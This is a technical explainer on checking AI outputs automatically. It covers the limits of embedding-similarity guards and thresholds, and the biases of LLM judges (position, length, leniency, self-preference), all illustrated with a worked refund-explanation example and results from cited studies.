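The audit is small, with only ten pairs in each cell of the two-by-two design, and most confidence intervals for individual results include chance. One model generated the pairs under one operator, mostly as short software or clinical instructions, and one annotator labelled them. Sample size doesn't easily explain the 0 out of 56, though. If the edits were independent, a guard that caught 10% of them would miss all 56 only about 0.3% of the time. A more serious doubt is whether other systems encounter the same kinds of edits, which a team can settle only by testing its own encoder on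 matched pairs from its own product. None of the four software test suites in the audit contained a pair with similar wording and opposite decisions.

### Encoders that detect changed facts

The best encoders did better in the audit than the guard's failure suggests. When reversals and paraphrases had the same overlap with the original, about 0.72, the two strongest encoders separated them with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. With wording held constant, reversals moved the vector more than restatements did in 29 of 36 comparisons. The embeddings therefore contain information that helps distinguish reversals from paraphrases, but a single threshold uses it poorly because the best threshold for close wording differed from the best one for distant wording by 0.11 to 0.56.

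Training can make an encoder more sensitive to facts. For each of 83,263 texts, Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, had a language model write a longer version with the same facts and a near-copy with one fact changed, such as beryllium in place of magnesium. A small general-purpose encoder gave the near-copy the higher similarity to the original in 99.58% of 8,327 test cases. The longer versions were about five times as long as the originals on average, so this is another comparison in which the text closer in meaning is further away in wording, and the 99.58% overstates how insensitive the encoder is to facts.

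After training, the faithful rewrite scored higher in 29.37% of cases, up from 0.42%. The gap between the two versions shifted in favor of the faithful rewrite in 98.5% of cases, but usually not enough to change which version scored higher.

A drawback of the training is that the new encoder penalises omissions, because the rewrites preserve every fact. For a football summary that experts had rated 5 out of 5 for consistency, similarity fell from 0.91 before training to 0.45 after. Over 1,600 summaries, the rank correlation between similarity and the experts' consistency ratings fell from 0.21 to 0.02. With such an encoder, the shop might reject a short, correct explanation because it omits a sentence from the model answer.

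Other researchers describe similar trade-offs. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that reweighting an existing encoder's vectors, without retraining it, makes them much more sensitive to negation, but that different tasks need different balances between topic and negation. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) reports that training an encoder to be sensitive to how words are combined makes it generalize less well in search. An encoder that suits a search engine may therefore be a poor choice for checking refund explanations, and vice versa.

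### Why thresholds do not transfer

A similarity threshold that works with one encoder can be far too strict or too loose with another. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, ran six common encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The encoders ranked the pairs about equally well, with rank correlations to the human ratings between 0.81 and 0.86. But 17.5% of the pairs passed a threshold of 0.8 with one encoder, and 84.5% passed with another. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.763 with one encoder and 0.189 with another.

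Encoders crowd their vectors into a narrow cone instead of spreading them evenly over all directions, so even unrelated texts have a fairly high cosine similarity. How high depends on how the developers trained the encoder. A team that changes its encoder therefore has to reset its similarity threshold, even if the new encoder ranks texts just as well.

Tacheny fitted a separate map from cosine to human ratings for each encoder. Of the pairs with a raw cosine of at least 0.8, people had also rated between 29.0% and 73.4% at least 0.8. With mapped scores and the same threshold, that share was between 78.9% and 85.9%. The maps were less accurate on two datasets that people had rated under different instructions, and gave scores that were too low. Because the maps keep the order of scores, they also can't correct the ranking when "a refund is not due" scores above a correct paraphrase.

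Thresholds don't carry over well between kinds of text either. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) studies systems that reuse a stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one. At a threshold of 0.80, the error rate was 11.4% on one dataset and 34.3% on another, which consisted of short search queries. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut the error rates to 2.68% and 1.37%, but the share of questions matched to a stored answer fell from 99.7% to 36.1% on the first dataset and from 85.6% to 10.9% on the second.

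### Jobs that suit the score

Embedding similarity is far more reliable when the wrong candidates are about a different subject. The general-purpose encoder that failed on nearly all of Adeola's near-copies was also tested on texts rewritten in different styles. It ranked a restyled version of the same text above a different text 99.87% of the time.

This makes a low score useful for detecting off-topic answers. If a customer asks about the kettle and the assistant describes the shop's opening hours, the cosine with the model answer should be low. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of language models in medicine, reports an average cosine with the reference of 0.695 for answers an LLM judge marked correct and 0.284 for those it marked incorrect. The scores of individual correct and incorrect answers may still overlap, and the judge's errors affect both averages. The shop could reasonably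 use a low cosine as a warning, but it should not take a high one as evidence that the payment time is right.

Similarity also helps to find near-duplicates, such as requests in a large test set that differ by only a few words. Deleting them automatically is riskier. A filter in the LangChain toolkit removes texts with a cosine similarity above 0.95. In Frias's audit, between 20% and 90% of the time, depending on the encoder, it dropped a document that disagreed with the one it kept. A test set needs both "my refund is due" and "my refund is not due", so someone should look at the pairs before removing any.

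Retrieving similar labelled cases is perhaps the safest use, since it needs a ranking but no threshold. When a reviewer at the shop opens the kettle explanation, the software can show the five most similar explanations that people have already labelled. Some may state 5 working days and others 14. Here it helps that the encoder places them close together, because the reviewer can see which ones people rejected and why.

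## LLM judges: how a score is produced and where it goes wrong

To catch the 14-day deadline in the kettle explanation, an LLM judge needs the refund policy in its prompt. An invented prompt for the shop might read:

> You check the explanations that an online shop sends with its refunds.
>
> Customer's request: "I've sent back the kettle from order 4471. When do I get my money?"
>
> Order: kettle, $40, returned. Lamp, $60, kept.
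>
> Policy: refunds reach the customer's card within 5 working days.
>
> Explanation to check: "We have refunded $40 for your kettle. The money will reach your card within 14 working days."
>
> Criterion: the explanation names the item, the amount and the payment time in the current policy.
>
> First write one sentence comparing the explanation with the order and the policy. Then write PASS or REJECT on a new line.

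The comparison comes before the verdict because a language model writes one token at a time, and a comparison written afterward could not influence the verdict.

### Formats and scores

With this prompt, the judge gives a verdict on a single output. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) describes scoring one response and choosing between two as well-established formats. A gate needs the first format because each explanation or build has to pass or fail by itself. The second suits a choice between two versions of the assistant. In a third format, the judge gets a reference answer and checks whether the output agrees with it. The policy line in the shop's prompt serves as a partial reference answer.

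If a rubric has several criteria, the judge can score them in separate requests or all in one. Separate requests are meant to prevent a halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the scores on the others. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tried both methods with three LLM judges on nine sets of human-rated outputs and reached the same main conclusions either way.

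There are also two ways to read off a number. The simpler one is to take the score that the judge writes. The other uses the probability that the model assigns to each possible score:

expected score = sum of (score × probability of that score)

Suppose a judge gives one explanation probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for scores of 3, 4 and 5, and gives another 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the expected scores are 3.8 and 4.2. The expected score keeps information that the most likely score discards, although not every hosted model returns the probabilities needed to calculate it.

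The expected score isn't always more accurate than the most likely score. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested two "decision models", which return probabilities over a fixed set of answers and write no text. They compared the two scores with human labels on seven sets of outputs with graded ratings. For one model, the expected score matched the labels significantly more often on four sets and never significantly less often. For the other model, it was better on two sets and worse on two.

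### Swapping the order and repeating the call

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions with human preferences. They found that the order of two answers can affect a judge's choice, and that judges favoured longer answers and their own outputs. They also found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences about as often as people agreed with each other.

Showing a judge the same two outputs in both orders tests for position bias. If it picks the output shown first both times, or the one shown second both times, it is choosing by position. But a judge may also change its verdict when the prompt stays the same, so the swap test needs to be paired with repeated identical calls.

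Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran both tests in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. Four models summarised science articles from the Guardian, and four judges had to choose the better of two summaries. The table gives results for 50 articles, with the summaries placed before the article. The second column is a range over three runs.

| Judge | Verdict changes when the call is repeated | Winner changes when the order is swapped |
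|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6% | 45.3–46.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1% | 31.0–32.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8% | 42.3–46.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 14.9% | 20.7–26.0% |

A judge that picked winners at random would score about 50% in both columns. GPT-4o-mini scores close to 50% in the second column but is almost perfectly repeatable, so repeating its calls would not reveal that order affects its choices. The two figures are much closer for GPT-OSS-120b. If order had no effect on this judge, swapping the order would be equivalent to repeating the call and would change about 15% of the winners, so more than half of its reversals may be ordinary variation between runs.

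The preferred position depended on the prompt's layout. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second in both orders for 1%. With the article last, these figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

Results for the same model also differ between studies. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, order affected GPT-4o-mini's verdict in 329 cases, and in 273 of these it chose whichever summary came second. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second position even more strongly in that study, but showed little bias on MT-Bench in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which tested 21 judges. A published bias figure for a model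 is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave with another team's prompt.

Norman and colleagues measured how far the first position's share of wins was from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, for which one position won about 69% of the time. Despite this bias, Qwen 3 8B had a repeat reliability above 0.95, as did Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.125). An average like this can also hide reversals that go in opposite directions. In one of two experiments in *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a decision model had an average position bias of 0.003, yet 8.5% of its winners changed when the order was swapped. Shi, Ma and colleagues therefore have good reason to use three separate measures in *Judging the Judges*: stability under repetition, consistency under swapping, and balance between the positions.

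Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't easily tell which summary is better. That fits their data, in which judges disagreed with themselves far more about informativeness than about fluency. But it doesn't explain every case in *Tampered ML* (2026), which asked models to choose between an original research design and one with a planted flaw. When Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in only one order, its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw 92% of the time, so it could usually tell the designs apart.

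The usual remedy is to call the judge with the outputs in both orders and record a win only if the same output wins both times. Averaging the two verdicts is a similar remedy. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) did this for 50 open-weight judges, and mean agreement with human labels over eight benchmarks rose from 0.577 to 0.625. Both methods double the number of calls.

Letting the judge answer "equal" is less reliable. With a simple question about overall preference, offering this option increased inconsistency in six of the eight settings that Zarei and colleagues tested. It raised DeepSeek-V3.1's share of reversals from 53% to 70% when the article came first, even though the model almost never answered "equal". Asking about each criterion separately, while still forcing a choice, increased inconsistency in seven of the eight settings. Inconsistency then fell by 44% to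 65% when judges also wrote an analysis of each summary first and could answer "equal". This made it lower than with the simple question and a forced choice in seven of the eight settings. But only 9% to 29% of the comparisons produced the same winner in both orders, because judges mostly answered "equal" twice. Human labels would be needed to tell how many of those ties were correct.

Repeated calls need a different remedy. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to 0 helps with some models, but GPT-5-mini offers no such setting and GPT-OSS-120b still samples while it reasons. A team can take a majority vote instead. If a judge departs from its usual verdict in 10% of calls, independently each time, the majority of three calls departs from it in 2.8% of cases:

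3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Voting doesn't help when the judge's usual verdict is wrong. If the refund judge nearly always passes the 14-day explanation, taking the majority of three votes makes that mistake even more likely. Voting matters less for a release gate than for an answer gate, because many of the verdict changes between runs cancel out in a pass rate.

### Length and formatting

In Zarei and colleagues' first comparison, the longer summary won 74% of the time. After they had the models rewrite each summary until it was close to a tenth of the article's length, the longer one won only 57% of the time.

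Part of the drop probably has causes other than bias. The typical first draft from one of the four models was 23% of the requested length, and a summary that short has probably left out important facts. Rewriting can also change the content. The experiment shows that length was strongly associated with winning, and that controlling length removed most of that association.

Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict on MT-Bench. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, while Zarei and colleagues measured about 0.25 before they controlled length. Newer models can't explain this gap, because both studies included GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b, but the task and the prompt differed. Correlation also isn't a clean measure of bias, since a judge should prefer longer answers if they are better.

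Matched pairs avoid this problem. The shop can take an acceptable explanation and add a sentence that contains no information, such as "We appreciate your patience in this matter," put the same words into bullet points, or set the amount in bold. These edits don't change anything the rubric covers, so the verdict shouldn't change beyond the variation between repeated calls. The shop should also test unacceptable explanations this way, because it is more dangerous for a few polite sentences to turn a rejection into a pass.

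If a team already has many comparisons by people and by a judge, it can estimate the effect of length with a regression. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose such a method, which also appeared at the ICML conference in 2026 as *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. In simplified form:

log-odds that the first-listed model wins = baseline + effect of the pair of models + effect of the grader + grader's length slope × difference in length

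Each grader, human or LLM, has its own length slope. In an invented example, a judge with a slope of 0.01 per token compares two answers that are otherwise evenly matched. If the first is 50 tokens longer, its log-odds of winning rise by 0.5, which raises its chance of winning from 50% to 62%. People may have a positive slope too, perhaps because longer answers contain more useful detail, so what matters is how much steeper the judge's slope is than theirs. The paper uses only simulated data, which show that the method can separate these effects but don't measure any real judge's length bias.

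### Strict and lenient judges

Suppose people give four explanations scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is a perfect 1, but every judge score is one point too high. With a pass threshold of 4, people pass one explanation and the judge passes two. A constant offset like this is easy to find by subtracting the mean human score from the mean judge score on the same outputs, but it doesn't show up in a report that gives only correlations.

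Dubois and colleagues' method also estimates the offset, by treating scores from 1 to 10 as slices of a continuous scale and measuring how far each grader's scores are shifted along it. In one simulated example, the graders' agreement was worse than chance but rose substantially once the researchers removed the shifts, so the graders had disagreed mainly about how strict to be. A clearer rubric or a new threshold can fix a difference in strictness much more easily than it can fix random scoring.

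LLM judges can score too high or too low. Rao and Callison-Burch found that all three LLM judges gave lower scores than people on average on six of the seven sets with graded ratings. On essays by English learners, the judges gave exactly the human score only 14% to 30% of the time, whereas individual raters matched the rounded average of the other raters 51% of the time. The judges may have been too strict, but the different instructions may also have contributed to the gap. The judges used the researchers' version of the rubric, while the raters had used the original instructions and may have shared conventions that the new version didn't mention.

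For pass-or-reject verdicts, leniency appears as false passes. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems:

| Scorer | False rejections | False passes |
|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 10.4% | 0% |
| LLM verifier | 16.2% | 33.6% |

Gupta and Joshi define error rates as the share of right answers rejected and the share of wrong answers accepted. If the percentages follow that definition, Youden's J is 0.90 for the rule checker and 0.50 for the model. Making the model stricter wouldn't close the gap, because it already rejected more right answers than the rule checker did. The result may not hold in all subjects, since rules do much worse on science answers with units and sentences.

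The survey concludes that model-based verifiers generally lean towards accepting answers. Some judges even approve empty or contentless answers, so every test of a judge should include a few such answers. One of the exceptions, a specialised mathematics model, passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

### Questions that the judge cannot answer

A judge that can't work out the right answer has to rely on other signs of quality, such as confident wording. Without reference answers, one verifier in Gupta and Joshi's survey rejected 0.6% of the correct answers in the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% in the hardest. As the models writing the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17%, perhaps because stronger models' mistakes are harder to see.

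A test based on people's preferences may not reveal this weakness. Norman and colleagues measured judges' agreement with human labels on MT-Bench and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.451 for GPT-4o and 0.489 for Claude Opus 4.6. On JudgeBench, where the labels depend on which answer is objectively correct, kappa was 0.309 for GPT-4o and 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

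Adding a reference changes the judge's task from solving the problem to comparing two answers, which is usually easier. In the kettle example, even the most capable judge would need a reference, because 5 and 14 working days are both plausible payment times and only the shop's policy determines which is right. The shop can test the reference's effect by giving the judge two explanations that differ only in the number of days, first without the policy line and then with it. If the judge still passes both with the policy line, the missing information wasn't the only problem.

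Hard cases remain difficult for judges even when they have a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a benchmark that gave verifiers reference answers. General-purpose LLMs lost about 20 points of accuracy on its hard items, and the best systems lost about 8.

### Reading a judge's activations

The methods described so far take the score from the judge's written verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram examined whether the model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while it reads the prompt, can provide a better score. For each of 64 open-weight judges, they trained a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the human label from the activations and leaves the judge unchanged.

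The largest gain was on the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the answer that looks better is deliberately the worse one. Averaged over both answer orders, the verdicts of 50 judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, which is below chance. The probes reached 84.6%. But the human labels favored the shorter answer so often that always choosing it would have scored 79.9%. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when trained on shuffled labels. The 68.6% result is better evidence than the 84.6% that the activations contained useful information about quality that the verdicts didn't reflect.

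The probes' gain over order-averaged verdicts disappeared on benchmarks where answer length barely predicted the human label. On JudgeBench, for example, verdicts averaged over both orders agreed with the labels 54.5% of the time and the probes 54.8%. Across the eight benchmarks, the better length alone predicted the label, the more the probes improved on the raw verdicts (rank correlation 0.90). A team can therefore estimate whether a probe is worth training using only labelled answers and their lengths.

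The researchers also removed a judge's length bias by deleting one direction from its activations, but its agreement with human labels stayed the same. A judge can therefore pass a matched-pair test on length without having become more accurate.

In two further tasks, judges scored answers in Indian languages one at a time against a rubric. The probes did no better than the judges' scores. Mukherjee and Sitaram had predicted this, because a judge that sees only one answer can't prefer it to another for being longer or coming first. With only 80 human scores per task, a modest gain could have gone unnoticed. But the shop's judge also scores one explanation at a time, so these results give little reason to expect that a probe would catch the 14-day deadline more often than the judge does. A probe would also need human labels to train it and a model whose activations the shop can read.

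## Why a judge measures what its model values

The refund judge passes an explanation only if the item, the amount and the payment time are all right. Many rubrics are looser. Suppose the shop had asked whether explanations are "accurate, clear and friendly". One explanation gives the amount and the date in a single curt sentence. Another is warm and thorough, but the date is hard to find. The rubric doesn't specify which is better, so the score depends partly on what the judge's model learned in training about good answers.

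If this is right, judges that identify the same qualities in two answers should still choose different winners. Each judge's priorities should be stable, and written instructions should only partly override them. Judges should also favour answers from their own model, since a model presumably writes the kind of answer it prefers. The evidence for these predictions varies in strength.

### Shared readings, different winners

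*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu et al., 2026) tested 21 LLM judges, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. Each judge chose the better answer in every pair. In separate calls, it also decided which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, warmth, detail and factual accuracy. The researchers asked each attribute question twice, swapping the order of the answers, which took 182.7 million calls. They kept only the judgments that stayed the same.

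One user asked for the best home workout routine. The first answer said that it depends on the person and recommended seeing a doctor and a trainer, while the second listed exercises. Of 19 judges, 8 preferred the first answer and 11 the second, but all 19 rated the second more specific, and all 18 whose judgments of insightfulness were consistent rated the first more insightful.

This pattern held across the collection. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of their attribute readings, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. Both figures exclude two small models that mostly picked whichever answer came second. With all 21 judges included, those who chose different winners agreed on 83.6% of their readings.

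When the winners differed, the judges' 85.9% agreement on attributes depended on the filter for consistent readings, which left both judges with a usable reading for only 22% of the attributes. With readings from one order only, agreement drops to 69.5%, and over all pairs the judges then agree on attributes no more often than on the winner (76.5% and 76.7%). The high agreement therefore applies to differences clear enough for both judges to report the same way in both orders.

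Agreement was also much lower on some of the attributes that matter most. When judges chose different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time on which answer was more harmful, but only 66.0% on which had the more correct final answer and 64.2% on which was more factually accurate. Guessing would give about 50%. Judges therefore often disagree about which answer is factually right, as well as about which qualities matter more. In the invented shop example, changing a judge's priorities won't help if it treats 14 working days as the correct payment time.

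### Weights fitted to each judge's choices

To measure priorities, Cao and colleagues fitted a logistic model that predicts each judge's choices from its attribute readings:

chance that the judge chooses answer A = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d is 1 if A has more of an attribute, −1 if B has more, and 0 if the judge gave no consistent reading. Each w is the weight of that attribute, and b is a general lean towards A. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the sum into a probability.

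In an invented example, two judges agree that explanation A is clearer and that B is warmer and more detailed. The first judge has weights of 1.2 for clarity, 0.3 for warmth and 0.4 for detail. With b at 0, its sum is 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.5, so it chooses A with a probability of 62%. The second has weights of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, so its sum is −0.8 and it chooses A with a probability of 31%.

The fitted weights were stable within each judge but differed between judges. When the researchers fitted them separately on two halves of the data, the corrected correlation between the two sets was at least 0.911 for every judge. The average correlation between judges was 0.609. Sampling noise can't explain the difference between judges, because simulated judges with identical true weights had an average correlation of 0.944. Different readings don't explain it either. When the researchers refitted every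 judge's weights using the majority's readings instead of its own, the average correlation between judges was 0.575. The refitted models predicted the judges' choices almost as well as before (82.0% against 82.2%).

With these shared readings, correctness had a positive weight for all 19 judges, but its importance varied. Google's Gemma 4 31B weighted instruction-following above correctness, while the older Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy above it. For Mistral Small, formatting had the largest positive weight. A team that replaces its judge with a newer model from the same family may therefore change what its scores measure.

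The weights show which readings predict a judge's choices, but the model may not reach its choices that way. Differences in weights also don't explain all the disagreement between judges. In one test, the researchers kept a judge's weights but replaced its readings with another judge's, and the accuracy of the predicted choices fell from 82.2% to 73.9%. Replacing the weights and keeping the readings reduced it only to 79.9%. The two replacements aren't equal in size, so the test can't show which matters more, but it suggests that judges differ in their readings as well as their weights.

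Another comparison supports this. When two judges shared at least 20 usable readings and agreed on all of them, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. This can happen when judges weight the same attributes differently. But the share fell to 7.5% when the researchers required 40 shared readings, so some of the 14.5% probably comes from attributes on which a judge had no usable reading.

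All of this concerns choices between two answers. A judge that passes or rejects a single output faces the same conflict between criteria if its rubric is loose, but it has much less room to decide which criteria matter more if the rubric makes every one mandatory.

### Instructions that go against the usual preference

How a judge weighs the features of an answer would matter less if people weighed them the same way. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, compared judges with people on 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. Researchers had already picked a winner in each pair. Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs to four open-weight judges, with a prompt that named relevance, accuracy, clarity and appropriate use of citations but didn't say how much each should count, and then used a regression to estimate how much each feature of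 an answer changed its chance of winning.

People slightly preferred answers with fewer citations. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference in citation count lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. The drop was 12.8 points for Skywork, a model trained specifically as a judge, while two of the other judges showed no significant effect. Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured longer answers, but people showed no clear preference on length.

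The pattern changed on a second dataset of 169 pairs, where people favoured longer answers more strongly than any judge did, by 21.4 points per standard deviation compared with at most 11.2 for the judges. People also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list, while the judges showed no comparable penalty. Some of these gaps may reflect differences in available information rather than priorities, because the people could open the cited sources and the judges couldn't.

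One way to correct a judge's bias is to tell it what to ignore. When Hou and colleagues added an instruction against length bias, at least 97% of each judge's verdicts stayed the same. Many of those verdicts would have been the same without any length bias, but if the judges strongly preferred longer answers, an effective instruction should have changed more verdicts.

Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, tested instructions more directly. They took 10,794 comparisons from LMArena, a website where users vote between two chatbot answers, and selected everyday and creative requests with no single right answer. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote one set of criteria favouring the first answer and another favouring the second. A judge that only followed the criteria would do about equally well with either set.

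On requests about topics held out for testing, GPT-4.1 followed the criteria 95.7% of the time when the criteria favoured the answer the user had chosen, and 89.3% when they favoured the one the user had rejected. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures were 95.1% and 83.3%, so its error rate more than tripled. Jia and colleagues conclude that these models learned the crowd's average preferences in training and still lean towards them when the prompt specifies something else.

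Their experiment doesn't observe training, and the drift may instead have arisen because GPT-4o was worse at writing criteria that clearly favour the weaker answer. A small model that the researchers fine-tuned on such criteria followed them 97.0% of the time for chosen answers and 97.5% for rejected ones, so the criteria did contain enough information to identify the intended answer. But that model may also have learned GPT-4o's habits in writing criteria. The evidence that the judges drift is therefore stronger than the evidence for why they do.

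A team with unusual requirements can act on the description alone. If the shop wants two-sentence explanations without apologies, its test cases should include long, apologetic explanations that are otherwise correct. A judge could keep passing these and still show high overall agreement with human labels.

### Learning the weights from labels

If a judge's weights don't suit the task, a team can replace them. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute readings and fitted new weights to each dataset's labels, using 75% of the pairs. On the remaining pairs, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved.

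Nearly a third of that gain comes from one dataset, RM-Bench. The researchers used only pairs in which the right answer was plain and the wrong one was elaborately formatted, so weights that penalise formatting and length are almost enough to identify the right answer. Agreement on RM-Bench rose from 65.05% to 94.44%. Without this dataset, the average gain is 3.99 points.

Some of the remaining gain may come from using both answer orders rather than from the new weights. The attribute readings use both orders, while the original verdicts use only one. Mukherjee and Sitaram's judges gained about five points just from averaging their verdicts over both orders. A fairer comparison would apply each judge's own fitted weights and the new weights to the same readings.

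Reweighting also did harm on JudgeBench, where labels depend on objective correctness. Average agreement fell by 2.35 points, and Kimi K3, the strongest judge there, fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. A capable judge can work out the right answer and base its verdict on that. A weighted sum of 87 comparisons probably loses much of this ability, especially when the weights are learned from only 463 labelled pairs.

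The researchers used four judges to compare reweighting with fine-tuning and with a rubric. Fine-tuning trains the judge model itself on the labels. The rubric named the six attributes with the largest weights in the fit to the labels and left the judge to combine them. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which each method matched the label.

| Method | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama 4 Scout |
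|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 63.8 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Rubric with six attributes | 66.8 | 68.1 | 73.3 | 68.1 |
| Reweighting, same six attributes | 68.6 | 70.9 | 73.3 | 70.7 |
| Fine-tuning, 256 labels per dataset | 65.7 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 64.8 |
| Reweighting, 256 labels per dataset | 67.8 | 70.8 | 72.5 | 70.2 |
| Fine-tuning, all labels | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 68.5 |
| Reweighting, all labels | 69.5 | 71.6 | 74.3 | 72.0 |

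With 256 labels per dataset, reweighting beat fine-tuning on all four judges. With all the labels, typically about 2,000 per dataset, fine-tuning did better on three of them. Fine-tuning can change which features a judge detects as well as how much weight it gives them, but it needs many more examples to do so reliably.

The rubric helped every judge, and on the best of the four it did as well as reweighting. The advantage of explicit weights may therefore be smaller for stronger judges, although one model is weak evidence. Six attributes also achieved most of what 87 did, with 12 calls per pair instead of 174 when each attribute is read in both orders.

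### Self-preference

A judge shows self-preference when it favors its own model's answers over equally good ones. Measuring this requires an independent standard of quality, because the judge is right to prefer its own model's answers when they are better.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use human scores as that standard. In simplified form, their regression is:

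judge's score = judge's leniency + slope × human score + self-preference + family preference + error

The self-preference term applies only when the judge's own model wrote the answer, and the family term only when a related model did. Suppose the slope is 0.8, the self-preference 0.25 and the leniency 0. An answer with a human score of 0.5 then gets 0.65 if the judge's own model wrote it and 0.40 if an unrelated model did. Without the leniency term, a judge that is generous to everyone would seem to favour itself whenever its scores exceeded the human ones.

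Nine models answered 596 prompts and scored their own and one another's answers. Three people also scored each answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed positive self-preference, two older Claude models showed almost none, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than equally good ones. The human scores were an imperfect standard. All three people gave the same score 81% of the time, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.28 (Krippendorff's alpha). If people missed some of what made a strong model's answers better, the regression would count that advantage as self-preference.

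A study of newer models found a positive effect in every judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians. The same models then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who had written them. The main measure holds the answer fixed and changes the judge:

rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the judge whose model wrote the answer

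If a judge ranks an answer from its own model third and the other judges rank it fourth on average, the judge's bias is 1 position. The bias averaged 1.22 positions across all eight judges, with a 95% interval from 1.18 to 1.26. Individual judges ranged from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Claude Opus 5's bias of 0.97 is close to the highest possible, because the other judges already placed its answers about second on average. Qwen's small bias may be partly noise. A judge that ranks somewhat at random moves every answer towards the middle, which lifts answers that other judges place near the bottom. Noise can't explain GPT-5.6 Terra's bias of 2.22, because the other judges ranked its answers above the middle and noise would have moved them down.

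The judges in the main test scored each answer on five criteria, including accuracy and completeness, before ranking the answers. On a random 100 of the questions, the researchers removed this rubric, and the bias was 1.26 positions. The experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that rubric design is ineffective against self-preference, because the rubric set no priorities among its criteria and the prompt told judges that their rankings didn't have to follow their scores. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower rubric scores than the other judges did, yet ranked them more than two places higher. A rubric that determined the ranking might have worked better.

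Telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced the bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 on the same 200 questions, so recognising a name is not the main cause. Judges also ranked the two answers from their own family an average of 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did, though this average includes each judge's own answers.

These findings fit the view that a judge's preference for its own answers is one result of its general priorities. If a model has learned to value caution, it will write cautious answers and rank them higher than other judges do, whether or not it can recognise them as its own. But the study didn't measure how much weight each judge gave to qualities like caution, so this remains an interpretation. Physicians also hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so some judges may have ranked their own answers more accurately than the other seven did.

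### Replacing the judge's own wrong answer

Many earlier studies looked at cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and counted how often the judge still chose it. But as Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (ICML, 2026), a judge that can't answer a question itself will often choose a wrong answer no matter who wrote it.

Their control replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and keeps the competing answer. Self-preference is the difference:

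self-preference = chance of choosing its own wrong answer − chance of choosing another model's wrong answer

On MATH-500, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers 32.9% of the time, but it chose other models' wrong answers more often, 37.6% of the time, so its self-preference was −4.7 points. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time and other models' wrong answers 42.1% of the time, a self-preference of 23.3 points.

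The paper's headline figure of 89.6% is the average share of measured self-preference that the control removes. The results for individual judges support this reading, because their relative reductions average 89.6% across the 50 combinations of judge and task that remain after excluding four on news summaries. The introduction attributes this share to the judges' uncertainty, and the conclusion says that only 10.4% exceeds the control. The abstract, however, can be read as saying that the results that remain significant contain 89.6% of the effect.

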